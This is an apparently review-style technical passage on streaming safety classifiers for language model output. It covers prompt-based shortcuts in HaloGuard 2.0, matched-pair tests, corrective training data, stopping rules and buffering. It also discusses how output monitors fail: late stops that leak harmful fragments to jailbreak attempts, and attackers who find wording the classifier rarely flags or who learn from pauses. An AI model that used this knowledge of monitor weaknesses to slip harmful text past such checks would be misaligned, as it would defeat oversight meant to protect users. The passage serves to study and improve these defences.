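A classifier that flags the pesticide answer at sentence 2 may have found a warning sign in the response, or it may have judged only the question. Its recall is the same either way, but a classifier that judges only the question also raises a false alarm when the model answers that question safely. Lenin and colleagues call this reliance on the question the prompt shortcut, and they tested their own classifier, HaloGuard 2.0, for it.

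### Why a classifier can ignore the answer

Training favours clues in the prompt. Only 2.2% of the unsafe responses in Lenin and colleagues' first corpus open with safe text, so the classifier rarely has to detect a change from safe to unsafe text. The prompt is also available at every token, so a clue in it can improve all 400 scores for a 400-token response, while a phrase that reveals harm at token 200 can improve only the later ones.

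In the corpus, 264,059 of the 478,532 responses are to prompts from its harmful categories. Suppose these include all 144,721 unsafe responses and all 94,455 refusals. A classifier that flagged every response to a harmful prompt would have an F1 of 71%. If it left the refusals unflagged, its F1 would be 92%, and it would rarely have to process more than the first sentence of a response, because refusals are usually recognizable from their opening words.

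Other training data has a similar pattern. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined WildGuardMix, a public collection that includes 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. About half of these responses (10,651) are refusals, all labeled "harmless". Feng and colleagues also found that many public classifiers rely too heavily on refusal wording when they judge a response.

### The matched-pair test

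A matched pair consists of a harmful and a harmless response to the same prompt, so a classifier cannot tell them apart from the prompt alone. Lenin and colleagues built 332 pairs in which the harmful response starts harmlessly and turns harmful partway through, while the other stays harmless throughout. For the pesticide question, the harmless response might explain, after sentence 4, how regulators restrict the most toxic compounds. The test prompts do not appear in the training data.

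The table shows the results for the base classifier, trained on the first corpus alone. It flagged 198 of the harmful responses and 152 of the harmless ones. The last column gives the number of pairs expected if the classifier flagged each twin independently of the other.

| Response flagged | Pairs | Share | Pairs expected if unrelated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful only (correct) | 46 | 13.9% | 107 |
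| Both | 152 | 45.8% | 91 |
| Neither | 134 | 40.4% | 73 |
| Harmless only | 0 | 0% | 61 |

The classifier never flagged only the harmless twin in a pair. If its verdicts on the two twins were unrelated, it would have done so in about 61 pairs. Something the twins share must therefore largely determine both verdicts, and Lenin and colleagues conclude that it is the prompt.

The classifier gave both twins the same verdict in 286 of the 332 pairs, and it never flagged only the harmless twin. Together, these results point to a shared cause, though the zero would mean little by itself because a perfect classifier would produce it too. In the other 46 pairs, the classifier flagged only the harmful twin. If chance had produced these differences, about half would have gone the wrong way, so the classifier does not seem to have ignored the response entirely. The prompt probably set most of the score,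 and the response then moved it slightly in the right direction.

However, twins also have similar vocabulary and length because of how they were produced, so a classifier that reacted to the word "toxic" in a response would often flag both. Lenin and colleagues have better evidence from an intermediate version of the classifier, which raised 37.4% of its false alarms within the first three tokens of the response. At the first token, its average score was 0.59 for responses that it would wrongly flag and 0.24 for those that it would not. The classifier can learn little from one token beyond whether a refusal is starting, so most of this gap must come from the prompt. The other 62.6% of false alarms came later and may depend more on the response's wording.

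The base classifier first flagged the harmful responses a median of 40 tokens before the onset. In the pesticide answer, that would be at the start of sentence 3. These flags are nearly uninformative in this test, because only 57% of the flagged responses were harmful, compared with half of all responses.

The 134 pairs without a flag show that the shortcut can also cause misses. If the prompt seems innocent, a classifier that relies on the prompt may still give a low score after the response has turned harmful.

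### Building the corrective data

Lenin and colleagues then built a second corpus of 106,043 responses to correct the base classifier's errors. They collected errors from their own development data and from the six public benchmarks also used for evaluation. When they checked 3,107 benchmark errors against their written policy, they attributed 66.6% to the classifier, 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to differences in policy, counting some errors twice. They sorted the genuine errors into types and used each type as a seed for new responses. The types included flags caused by the prompt, alarming words with innocent meanings ("coke" for the drink) and refusals that turn into answers.

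Every harmless response in this corpus is paired with a harmful response to the same prompt. Once the harmful response has passed its onset, the two have opposite labels, so the best score based on the prompt alone is 0.5. A classifier can do equally well without the prompt by always outputting 0.5, so relying on the prompt gives no advantage after the onset.

An earlier experiment shows why the harmful twins are necessary. Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding harmful twins. This halved the false-alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points. The classifier had apparently still learned to judge responses by topic, but now treated whole topics as safe instead of harmful.

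The two responses in a matched pair also have to come from the same model. With an early corrective corpus whose pairs came from different models, accuracy on matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on the benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the classifier had partly learned to recognise each model's style. A high matched-pair score is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has become better at detecting harm, unless the responses in each pair differ only in whether they are harmful.

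### Averaging two sets of weights

In the second training phase, Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the base classifier on the corrective corpus alone. This took 62 minutes on two H100 processors, compared with 4.6 hours for the first phase. In one early round, the corrected copy had a benchmark F1 of 69.1, lower than the base classifier's 72.8. A new classifier trained on both corpora together scored 70.7. The corrected copy made fewer of the old mistakes, but its scores fell into a narrower range, so no single threshold separated harmful from harmless responses as well as before.

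The released classifier averages the two models, weight by weight:

$$\theta_{\text{released}}=\tfrac12\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\tfrac12\,\theta_{\text{corrective}}$$

For a linear classifier, averaging the weights would average the two logits. A deep network is not linear, but the corrective model started from the base model's weights, and averaging models related in this way often works well. Suppose the base model gives the harmless twin a logit of 4 and the harmful twin a logit of 5, while the corrective model gives them −1 and 1. With a threshold of 2.5, the base model flags both twins and the corrective model flags neither. The averaged logits are 1.5 and 3, which flag only the harmful twin.

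However, averaging gives up part of the correction. In an earlier round, the equal average had an F1 of 81.0, and the corrective model alone had 76.3 (higher than the 69.1 above, perhaps because the rounds or stopping rules differed). But onset recall, apparently the share of mid-response shifts to harmful content that the classifier catches, was 47.6% for the average and 72.6% for the corrective model. Averaging therefore lost about five points of onset recall for each point of F1 it gained. A provider most concerned about responses like the pesticide answer might prefer the corrective model.

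### The benchmark results

The table compares the base and released classifiers with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, the strongest streaming classifier in Lenin and colleagues' comparison. The false-alarm and miss rates are for HaloGuard 2.0 before and after correction. In the last row, F1 is averaged over the benchmarks, and the error rates are calculated on all 12,347 responses pooled together.

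| Benchmark | Base F1 | Released F1 | False alarms (%) | Misses (%) | Qwen3Guard-Stream F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench | 91.6 | 96.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 15.5 → 7.0 | 84.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 71.7 | 81.7 | 28.5 → 17.7 | 31.2 → 21.1 | 67.6 |
| BeaverTails | 72.3 | 83.0 | 26.0 → 18.3 | 32.5 → 19.4 | 86.0 |
| XSTest | 68.0 | 85.4 | 14.1 → 5.4 | 14.1 → 6.4 | 88.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 74.1 | 83.5 | 27.7 → 27.0 | 23.9 → 7.9 | 83.1 |
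| WildGuardTest | 58.9 | 71.9 | 14.1 → 4.9 | 28.7 → 30.1 | 76.4 |
| All six | 72.8 | 83.6 | 23.0 → 14.3 | 30.2 → 19.5 | 81.0 |

F1 improved most on XSTest and WildGuardTest, which consist mostly of safe responses to prompts that sound harmful. On WildGuardTest, false alarms fell by about two-thirds while misses rose slightly. A classifier that relied less on the prompt would produce this pattern.

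The prompt shortcut probably does not explain the whole improvement. Lenin and colleagues attribute the English gain mainly to a drop in false alarms, from 1,465 to 912, but the pooled rates imply a larger drop in misses, from about 1,810 to 1,170. The corrective data also targeted innocent uses of alarming words, subtle harm and short responses, and no experiment separates the effect of the matched pairs from that of these additions. In the 17-language version, F1 rose from 64.9 to 83.1 after similar corrections, mostly because misses fell by 76%.

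These results come from the developers' own report, and the scores are probably too high because of how they used the benchmarks. They chose the stopping rule's two thresholds by searching for the values that worked best on the six benchmarks. When they instead chose thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half, the average F1 was 83.3 rather than 83.6. This check covers only the thresholds. They also used errors from the same benchmarks as seeds for the corrective data, and they do not report excluding the held-out halves from that step. Lenin and colleagues removed copies and near-copies of test responses, but the corrective data could still have trained the classifier on the kinds of mistakes that these benchmarks expose. A fairer test would use a benchmark that was not used in the correction.

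HaloGuard 2.0's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream also comes almost entirely from HarmBench and SafeRLHF. On the other four benchmarks, HaloGuard 2.0 averages about 81 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 83.5. That is still a good result for a much smaller model, at 0.8 billion parameters, but it does not show that the correction produced the better classifier overall.

Lenin and colleagues give no matched-pair score for the released model. A high score would have been easier to reach on the test pairs than on ordinary responses, because the pairs came from the same process as the corrective corpus. The report therefore gives clearer evidence that the base classifier relied on the shortcut than that the released one no longer does.

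### When the prompt is fair evidence

An output classifier still needs to see the prompt, because some responses make sense only with it. HaloGuard 2.0 reads the prompt for this reason. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a chatbot to check the tracking history of a missing parcel. The chatbot replies that it has approved a $250 refund. The question and the reply each look harmless, but together they show that the chatbot gave away money without authority.

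Akrout and colleagues also measured how well the prompt predicts whether a response is harmful. Their method represents each token as a list of numbers and fits one linear model to how these lists change through safe text and another to how they change through unsafe text. It then assigns new text to the class whose model predicts it better. With their smallest embedding model, the method classified 71% of BeaverTails exchanges correctly from the prompt alone, compared with about 57% for labeling every response harmful. Accuracy was 78.4% with the response alone and the same with the prompt and response together. For texts of at least 50 tokens, adding the prompt raised accuracy from 78.7% to 80.0%. The prompt is therefore useful evidence, but in this test it added little to the response.

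A forecasting classifier like the one Kavumba and colleagues built is designed to use the prompt as evidence. A flag at the first token can be a good forecast if nearly all of the model's answers to that prompt are harmful.

Early flags can also depend on how the training data was labeled. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that BeaverTails labels the question and answer together, so a dangerous question with a safe answer counts as safe. In many other datasets, however, the label depends partly on the prompt's intent. A classifier trained on those datasets may flag a refusal because it learned to do so from the labels, in which case the labels would need to change.

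*AERIC* (2026) describes a way to use the prompt as a reference point without letting it decide the verdict. One part of its monitor subtracts a summary $p$ of the prompt's hidden states from the current hidden state $h$, then computes the score $r=w\cdot(h-p)+b$. Training uses a harmful continuation $u$ and a harmless continuation $s$ of the same prompt, with the loss

$$\max\big(0,\;1-(r_u-r_s)\big)$$

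The difference $r_u-r_s$ equals $w\cdot(h_u-h_s)$, so the prompt summary cancels out, as does anything else the prompt adds equally to both hidden states. Only differences between the continuations can reduce the loss.

The full monitor combines this score with two others. On DiaSafety, a test of dialogue whose safety depends on context, it scored a harmful response above a harmless one 71% of the time, compared with 68% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on pairs.

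### The cost to people with lawful questions

Using the prompt harms users when the prompt alone is enough to stop the stream. Lenin and colleagues mention a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds, a security engineer who needs to understand an exploit to patch it, and a historian who studies chemical attacks in the First World War. If the classifier's score is already above the threshold at the first token, the stream stops before the rest of the answer can lower it, whether that answer would have been a careful explanation, a dangerous one, or a refusal.

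A classifier that flags responses because of their prompts can block many safe ones. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe, and most of the fine-tuned classifiers blocked more safe responses than harmful ones when given only the prompt. The 93% doesn't measure harm to lawful users, because many of the prompts were attempts to override a model's instructions, and many of the safe responses were probably refusals, which users lose little by not seeing. Blocking safe responses harms people who would have received a useful and harmless answer.

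*Safe responses matter* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that handle both images and text. It attributes excessive refusals to safety systems that judge the risk of the input without checking whether the output is harmful. Some of the models' answers to harmful requests were warnings that cited laws and regulations, and a system that checks only the prompt would block these too.

A provider that already checks prompts gains little from an output classifier that flags responses based on the prompt alone. The response begins only after the prompt has passed the first check, so such a flag mostly reverses that earlier decision.

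### Independent evidence

A limited search found no independent matched-pair test of a streaming classifier. The closest is the timing comparison in *NExT-Guard*, which attributes early flags to keywords. But the comparison includes no matched harmless examples, so it cannot separate the effect of keywords from that of the prompt.

Not every classifier relies mainly on the prompt, though. In the partial-generation study, Llama Guard gained almost all its accuracy from the response. About 490 of the 6,000 prompts in the study's seven-model corpus received both harmful and harmless responses, so a classifier could not label every response correctly from the prompt alone.

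That corpus could also supply an independent matched-pair test, as could SafeRLHF, whose test set pairs each prompt with two responses. Prompts with one harmful and one harmless response would form the matched pairs. *FanarGuard* (2025) used the full test set of 16,422 responses to 8,211 prompts. Neither source is ideal. In the seven-model corpus, a classifier could exploit differences in the models' writing styles, and SafeRLHF is one of the benchmarks whose errors helped shape HaloGuard 2.0's corrective data. Either source could be used to test whether a classifier's flags depend on the response, but testing whether they come at the right time would also require harmful responses that start harmlessly.

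Such a test should compare the twins' scores as well as the verdicts. With a threshold of 0.975, a classifier that scores the harmful twin 0.99 and the harmless one 0.98 flags both, and so does one that scores both 0.99. Only the second classifier's scores are unaffected by the response. HaloGuard 2.0's weights are public, so other researchers could run this comparison on it.

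## When to stop the stream

Even a good classifier can cut off too many harmless responses if its stopping rule is poor. If the rule is checked after every token, a 500-token response has 500 chances for a false alarm, and a single one can end the response.

### Five hundred chances to be wrong

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and any flag stops the stream. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of cutting off a harmless response of $n$ tokens is

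$$1-(1-0.0001)^n$$

If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, its errors are independent, and a single flag stops the stream, it will interrupt 1% of harmless 100-token answers, 4.9% of 500-token answers and 39% of 5,000-token answers. A written-out chain of thought can reach 5,000 tokens. To interrupt only one harmless 500-token answer in a thousand, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one token in 500,000.

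Correlation between neighbouring scores doesn't change the average number of wrong flags, which is 0.05 per 500-token response, but it bunches them together. The chance of a false alarm is

$$\frac{500\times 0.0001}{\text{average number of flags in a response that has any}}$$

The share of responses with at least one wrong flag is close to 5% if wrong flags mostly occur alone. It is 0.25% if responses with any wrong flags have 20 on average, and 0.01% if the classifier flags either every token of a response or none. The figure calculated by assuming that tokens are independent is therefore close to the worst case.

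Correlation also makes waiting for a second flag less useful. If mistakes were independent, requiring two flags in a row would reduce false alarms nearly 10,000-fold, cutting off only about 0.0005% of harmless 500-token responses. But if half of all wrong flags are followed immediately by another, a single-flag rule cuts off about 2.5% of these responses and a two-flag rule still cuts off 1.2%, so requiring a second flag only halves the false alarms.

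Repeated checking would do little damage if the scores were accurate forecasts. Suppose a provider stops every response whose score reaches $c$. With accurate scores, at least a share $c$ of the stopped responses would have turned out harmful if allowed to finish. So if a share $\pi$ of responses would end harmful, the provider would stop at most a share $\pi/c$ of all responses, however often it checked. With one harmful response in a thousand and a threshold of 0.95, that limit is about 0.105%. If a system interrupts 5% of harmless responses at this threshold, its scores are therefore inaccurate, and ambiguous openings alone can't explain the interruptions.

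Since nobody knows the correlations in advance, a provider has to measure false alarms on whole conversations. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their prompt and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts within three limits. The system could add at most 0.5 percentage points to refusals of multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points to refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and its false-positive rate on single-turn WildChat queries could be at most 5%. Rates measured this way already include the effect of correlation, but only for responses about as long as those in the test.

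The same threshold also has to work for every kind of traffic. Lenin and colleagues found that choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark raised average F1 by about three points, but they report results with a single rule because there is no way to tell which benchmark a request resembles once the classifier is deployed.

### Four rules on the same scores

The invented response below turns harmful at token 6. Its third token has an isolated high score, perhaps because an alarming word appears in a harmless phrase.

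| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The simplest rule stops at the first score of 0.9 or more. Li and colleagues use a rule called delay-$k$, which stops at the $k$th flagged token, wherever the earlier ones were. Qwen3Guard-Stream waits for two flagged tokens in a row. HaloGuard 2.0, the classifier that Lenin and colleagues built, stops at a single score of at least 0.975 or at two consecutive scores of at least 0.70:

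$$t^*=\min\{t:\ p_t\ge 0.975\ \text{ or }\ \min(p_{t-1},p_t)\ge 0.70\}$$

In the table, the first three rules count a score of 0.9 or more as a flag, and the service displays each token immediately.

| Rule | Stops at token | Harmful tokens shown | Shortest answer it can flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One flag | 3 | 0 | 1 token |
| Delay-$k$ with $k=4$ | 10 | 5 | 4 tokens |
| Two flags in a row | 9 | 4 | 2 tokens |
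| HaloGuard's two-part rule | 7 | 2 | 1 token |

The one-flag rule stops the stream before any harmful text appears here, but only because of an earlier stray score. If the response had stayed harmless and scored low after token 5, only this one of the four rules would have caused a false alarm. HaloGuard's rule stops earlier than the ordinary two-flag rule because it flags lower scores. With a threshold of 0.70, the two-flag rule would also stop at token 7.

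In HaloGuard's rule, the pair of moderate scores catches responses that drift gradually into harm, and the single very high score catches short harmful ones. Acting on a single score brings back some of the risk that repeated checking will cut off a harmless answer. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored above 0.975, independently of the others, this part of the rule alone would cut off about 0.5% of harmless 500-token answers.

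### Very short harmful answers

If a user asks which of two compounds kills faster, the answer may be a single name. A delay-4 rule can't flag that answer if it has fewer than four tokens. Lenin and colleagues therefore considered only rules that could flag a harmful response of one to three tokens. Rules that wait for a long run of high scores, or average over a long window, can do well on benchmarks because the benchmarks contain few short harmful answers.

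Their own 17-language classifier does not meet this requirement. It needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, so it cannot flag an answer of one or two tokens.

Flagging a short answer protects the user only if the service holds back each token until the classifier has scored it, or can remove text it has already displayed. Otherwise, a one-token answer is already complete on the screen when the flag comes, though the flag still counts as a success on a benchmark.

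### Waiting for more flags

Li and colleagues measured the effect of delay-$k$ on their Streaming Content Monitor, the classifier they trained with word labels. As $k$ rose from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Given the mix of harmful and harmless responses in their dataset, this means false alarms fell from about 15% to 1.5% of harmless responses, while misses rose from about 1% to 9% of harmful ones.

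The rule stops the stream after $k$ flags. The paper recommends a small $k$ for services such as content filters for children, where a miss matters most, and a larger one for customer service, where interruptions annoy users. It also argues for keeping $k$ below 10, because each extra flag the rule waits for can mean another harmful word on the screen.

Delay-$k$ is more prone to false alarms on long responses because its count never goes down. Four mistaken flags spread over several pages stop the stream just as four in one sentence do. The table shows the chance of a false alarm if the classifier wrongly flags each token independently with probability 1 in 1,000.

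| Rule | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| One flag | 39% | 99% |
| Four flags anywhere | 0.2% | 73% |
| Two flags in a row | 0.05% | 0.5% |

A provider that chose $k$ using short answers could therefore find the rule unusable for a model that writes out its reasoning. Counting only the flags in a recent window, for example the last 50 tokens, would remove most of this problem, as would the moving averages some probes use.

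### Wald's sequential test

Statisticians have studied the trade-off between error and delay since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for wartime quality inspection. An inspector tests items from a batch one at a time and, after each, accepts the batch, rejects it or tests another item. Applied to a response, with $x_i$ as the $i$th observation, the test keeps a running total:

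$$\Lambda_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{harmful})}{P(x_i\mid\text{harmless})}$$

Let $\alpha$ be the false-alarm rate the provider will tolerate and $\beta$ the miss rate. The test declares the response harmful when the total reaches $\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$ and harmless when it falls to $\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$. It continues while the total is between these boundaries. The error rates stay close to $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average.

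Suppose a classifier flags 30% of the tokens in harmful text and 1% of those in harmless text. Each flag adds $\log 30=3.40$ to the total, and each unflagged token subtracts 0.35. If the provider tolerates false alarms on 0.2% of harmless responses and misses on 5% of harmful ones, the boundaries are 6.16 and −2.99. Two flags at the start of a response bring the total to 6.80 and stop the stream. The result is similar to the two-flag rule, but it follows from stated error rates, and unflagged tokens gradually cancel the effect of an old flag.

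The same test fails on the pesticide answer, where the procedure doesn't begin until token 81. If the classifier flags none of the first nine tokens, the total drops to −3.12 and the test labels the response harmless. Wald's test assumes that all the evidence comes from the same source, as it does when a batch is either good or bad, but a response can turn harmful partway through.

E. S. Page designed his 1954 cumulative sum test to detect such changes. The test resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and it never ends by accepting the process as sound. In the example, the total would be zero at token 80, and two flags in the procedure would stop the stream if at most one unflagged token came between them. But the false-alarm rate is no longer fixed, because a long enough harmless response will trigger a stop.

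Streaming also violates the independence assumption that lets Wald's test add up evidence token by token. A streaming classifier computes each score from the whole prefix, so adding the scores would count the same words many times. If the score is an accurate forecast, its log-odds already combine the evidence from the prefix with the base rate of harm, so a single threshold on the score can replace Wald's upper boundary.

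The test also requires known probabilities. If an attacker finds wording that the classifier flags 3% of the time instead of 30%, the calculated error rates become meaningless. The test also can't always wait until it reaches a boundary, because the response may end after two tokens. Finally, Wald's result minimises the number of observations, but the effect of an extra observation here depends on the response. It does almost no harm when the response is harmless, but may expose the user to more text when the response is harmful.

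### Judging a chunk at a time

A rule can also check larger units, which reduces the number of decisions. If each check has a one-in-10,000 chance of error and the errors are independent, checking a 500-token response every ten tokens instead of every token lowers the false-alarm chance from 4.9% to 0.5%. The real reduction is probably smaller because the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated. Larger units also have more complete meanings. A fragment such as "Mixing these two products" may continue with a recipe or with a warning to store them apart.

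Yu and colleagues designed SentGuard around this idea. They call the units sentences, but their program splits the text at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. The average unit has only about ten tokens. SentGuard holds each unit in a buffer until the classifier has judged it together with the prompt and all the earlier text.

To train SentGuard, Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a dataset of about 61,500 examples in eight categories of harm. Some of its conversations come from Aegis 2.0, a publicly available safety dataset. For the rest, they generated potentially harmful requests and collected both safe and unsafe responses. They cut most of the 8,900 full conversations into prefixes, which make up 52,600 of the examples. Each example is labelled "unsafe" if harmful help has already appeared, "uncertain" if there are warning signs but not enough evidence,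 and "safe" otherwise. SentGuard's main results count "uncertain" as unsafe, which favours stopping early over avoiding false alarms.

The table shows results averaged over five test sets. The middle column is the share of unsafe responses flagged within the first two units (about 20 tokens). The last column is the share of safe responses flagged at any point.

| Classifier | Unsafe, flagged within two units | Safe, ever flagged |
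|---|---:|---:|
| SentGuard, 4 billion parameters | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 66.3% | 17.8% |

One of the five sets is StreamSafe's own test split, which should favour SentGuard. On the other four sets, SentGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream is smaller but still large. It flags 90.7% of unsafe responses within two units, compared with 77.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and flags 8.1% of safe responses at some point, compared with 8.5%.

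However, these results do not establish that judging chunks is better than judging tokens. Yu and colleagues called every classifier at the end of each chunk, including Qwen3Guard-Stream, which is built to score every token. Their comparison therefore measures which classifier judges a series of chunks best. To compare chunks with tokens, a researcher would have to run the same classifier with both kinds of stopping rule at matched false-alarm rates.

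Early stopping also saves computation. Depending on the test set, SentGuard stopped unsafe responses after 4.7% to 26.7% of their tokens, saving an average of 64 to 451 tokens per response. The delay simulation described in the opening section used average lengths and times, but real delays would vary from chunk to chunk. At 160 tokens per second, for example, a three-token chunk takes 19 milliseconds to write, less than the 36 milliseconds of an average check.

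The results also depend on how the program divides the text. SentGuard's splitter doesn't treat decimal numbers, abbreviations, web addresses or code specially, so it would cut "0.5 grams" after the decimal point. It might never find a boundary in a list without punctuation, and the buffer would then hold the list until the response ended. According to the SentGuard model card that FriendliAI hosts, users should divide text the same way during monitoring as elsewhere in their system, and a splitter that ignores Chinese punctuation will not divide Chinese text at all.

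### Harm that gets through before the stop

A classifier can correctly flag a response but stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues ran most of their automated tests on complete outputs, so a late stop counted as a success. To measure how often stops came too late, they separately tested 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts on the chemical weapons system. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts. When the output classifier had blocked a response, they cut it at the first token whose score passed the threshold. They then used a language model to compare each fragment with the answer of a model without safeguards, and it classified 117 fragments as harmful.

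The 117 late stops are 1.17% of all 10,000 attempts, but they are a larger share of the responses that the output classifier stopped, because the 10,000 include attempts that the prompt classifier blocked before the user could see any response. If the output classifier stopped 5,000 responses, 2.3% of its stops came too late, and if it stopped 1,000, 11.7% did. The published totals are not detailed enough to tell which figure is closer.

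Besides the 117 late stops, the system failed to block 330 attempts, some of which may have produced nothing useful to an attacker. Late stops therefore account for at least a quarter of the cases in which the user could have received a harmful answer. The count of late stops may also understate leakage, because a fragment containing one dangerous step could seem harmless next to a full set of instructions.

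In Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming contest, the deployment fault described in the opening section released up to 128 tokens after a flag, which made the defence look broken. For comparison, 128 tokens is about a fifth of the average Claude.ai response in their sample (607 tokens). When a response has just turned harmful, the next 128 tokens could contain most of a dangerous procedure.

Smaller delays of this kind can occur even when the system works correctly. If a model writes 100 tokens per second and the command to stop takes 200 milliseconds to arrive, the model writes 20 more tokens before it stops. A test that cuts a saved response exactly at the flag doesn't count these tokens. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers should test the deployed system as well as the classifier.

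### Holding text back

A buffer can absorb these delays. If a rule needs $d$ harmful tokens before it stops the stream, and the service always withholds the newest $b$ tokens, the user sees

$$\max(0,\ d-b)$$

harmful tokens. In the earlier series of scores, a five-token buffer would have reduced the leakage to zero under all four rules. At 40 tokens per second, a 20-token buffer makes the text appear half a second later. The delay doesn't grow with the length of the response, because the text then continues at its usual speed.

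A buffer also makes it safer to wait for several flags before stopping the stream. Waiting for four flags instead of one would otherwise show users more harmful text, but a long enough buffer holds all of that text back while the service waits. For this to work, the service must release text only after the classifier has checked it. If it releases text after a fixed time instead, unchecked tokens get through when the classifier is slow.

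The buffer also has to be long enough for cases that the classifier is slow to flag. When Zibakhsh and colleagues set the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream to flag at most 1% of safe responses, its median delay after the onset was 17 tokens, so a 17-token buffer would cover only about half of the harmful responses it caught. SentGuard's buffer can also release harmful text too early. In the pesticide answer, a comma might split sentence 5, and the first half could be on the screen before the second half showed its purpose. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their buffer does not prevent all exposure.

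An exact guarantee is possible for simple policies. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) presents a streaming mechanism whose result is equivalent to that of a specified buffered check. The guarantee applies only to a narrow text policy that the provider declares in advance, which could be a rule against a particular string of characters. The method cannot recognise a paraphrase or a sentence that is dangerous only in context, so it does not replace a trained classifier.

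For the most severe subjects, Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer, but there is a case for holding back the whole response until it has been classified. Text that a user has copied cannot be withdrawn. A synthesis route can also be spread over many harmless-looking sentences, so that it is recognizable only from the complete text. With the whole response held back, no harmful text gets out unless the full-response classifier misses it. Users would wait about 15 seconds for a 607-token response at 40 tokens per second. That would annoy most users of a chat product, but it may be acceptable if it affects only questions close to chemical weapons.

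Sharma and colleagues' reasoning about these subjects is an argument against such a long wait. They treat a dangerous project as a series of steps that must all succeed. In their illustration, each step has a 95% chance of success with an unguarded model's full detail and a 50% chance with half the detail. Over many steps, even a modest loss of detail sharply lowers the chance of finishing, so a leaked half-answer to one question would help an attacker little. They stress that this is only an illustration, since real steps depend on one another and people can recover from errors by asking again. The argument also doesn't apply when a single short passage is enough to cause harm, such as one describing a method of suicide.

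A service could use a low threshold to withhold new text and a high one to stop the response. After sentence 4 of the pesticide answer, with the forecast at 0.5, the service would show nothing new until the classifier had scored more text. The user would never see the procedure if it followed, and would notice only a pause if the answer stayed harmless and the score fell. Many false alarms would then cause only short delays, but an attacker might learn from the pauses which wording raises the score.

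### Putting a price on each mistake

A provider can compare stopping rules by their expected cost per response. Let $\pi$ be the share of responses that are harmful, $F$ the false-alarm rate, $M$ the miss rate and $L$ the average number of harmful tokens shown before a stop, counted over all harmful responses. If $c_F$, $c_M$ and $c_L$ are the costs of one false alarm, one miss and one leaked token, the total is

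$$C=(1-\pi)\,F\,c_F+\pi\,(M\,c_M+L\,c_L)$$

The delay-$k$ results show that the choice of $k$ depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With $k=1$, the Streaming Content Monitor raises false alarms on about 14.9% of harmless responses and misses 1% of harmful ones. With $k=10$, the rates are about 1.5% and 9%. If one response in a thousand is harmful, and ignoring leakage, changing $k$ from 10 to 1 adds about 134 false alarms per 1,000 responses and prevents 0.08 misses. This is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 1,700 times as bad as a false alarm. If one response in a hundred were harmful, the ratio would be about 170.

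Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the subject. A smaller $k$ reduces leakage because the rule stops the stream sooner, but a long enough buffer removes most of that advantage. Because subjects differ, a single rule will be too strict for some or too lenient for others. A classifier that also names the category of harm, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does, allows a separate rule for each. The strict and loose modes in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* allow a similar choice by audience, so a children's service could use the strict mode.

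It is hard to estimate how bad each kind of mistake is. A provider can instead limit one kind and reduce the others as far as possible, as Sharma and colleagues did when they fixed the acceptable increase in refusals before choosing their thresholds. Choosing the limit still involves weighing the mistakes against each other. A provider that accepts 50 more false alarms to prevent one more miss has treated the miss as at least 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

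How much a user loses to a false alarm also depends on what the service does after a flag. Lenin and colleagues leave this to the application, which can cut the response off, replace the rest with a safe completion, or let it finish and send it for review. A nurse who asks about overdose thresholds loses the answer if the response is cut off, may still get a useful one if the rest is replaced, and loses nothing if the response is only reviewed. But review comes too late to keep a dangerous procedure from the user, so it suits only harmful content that the provider can tolerate showing once.
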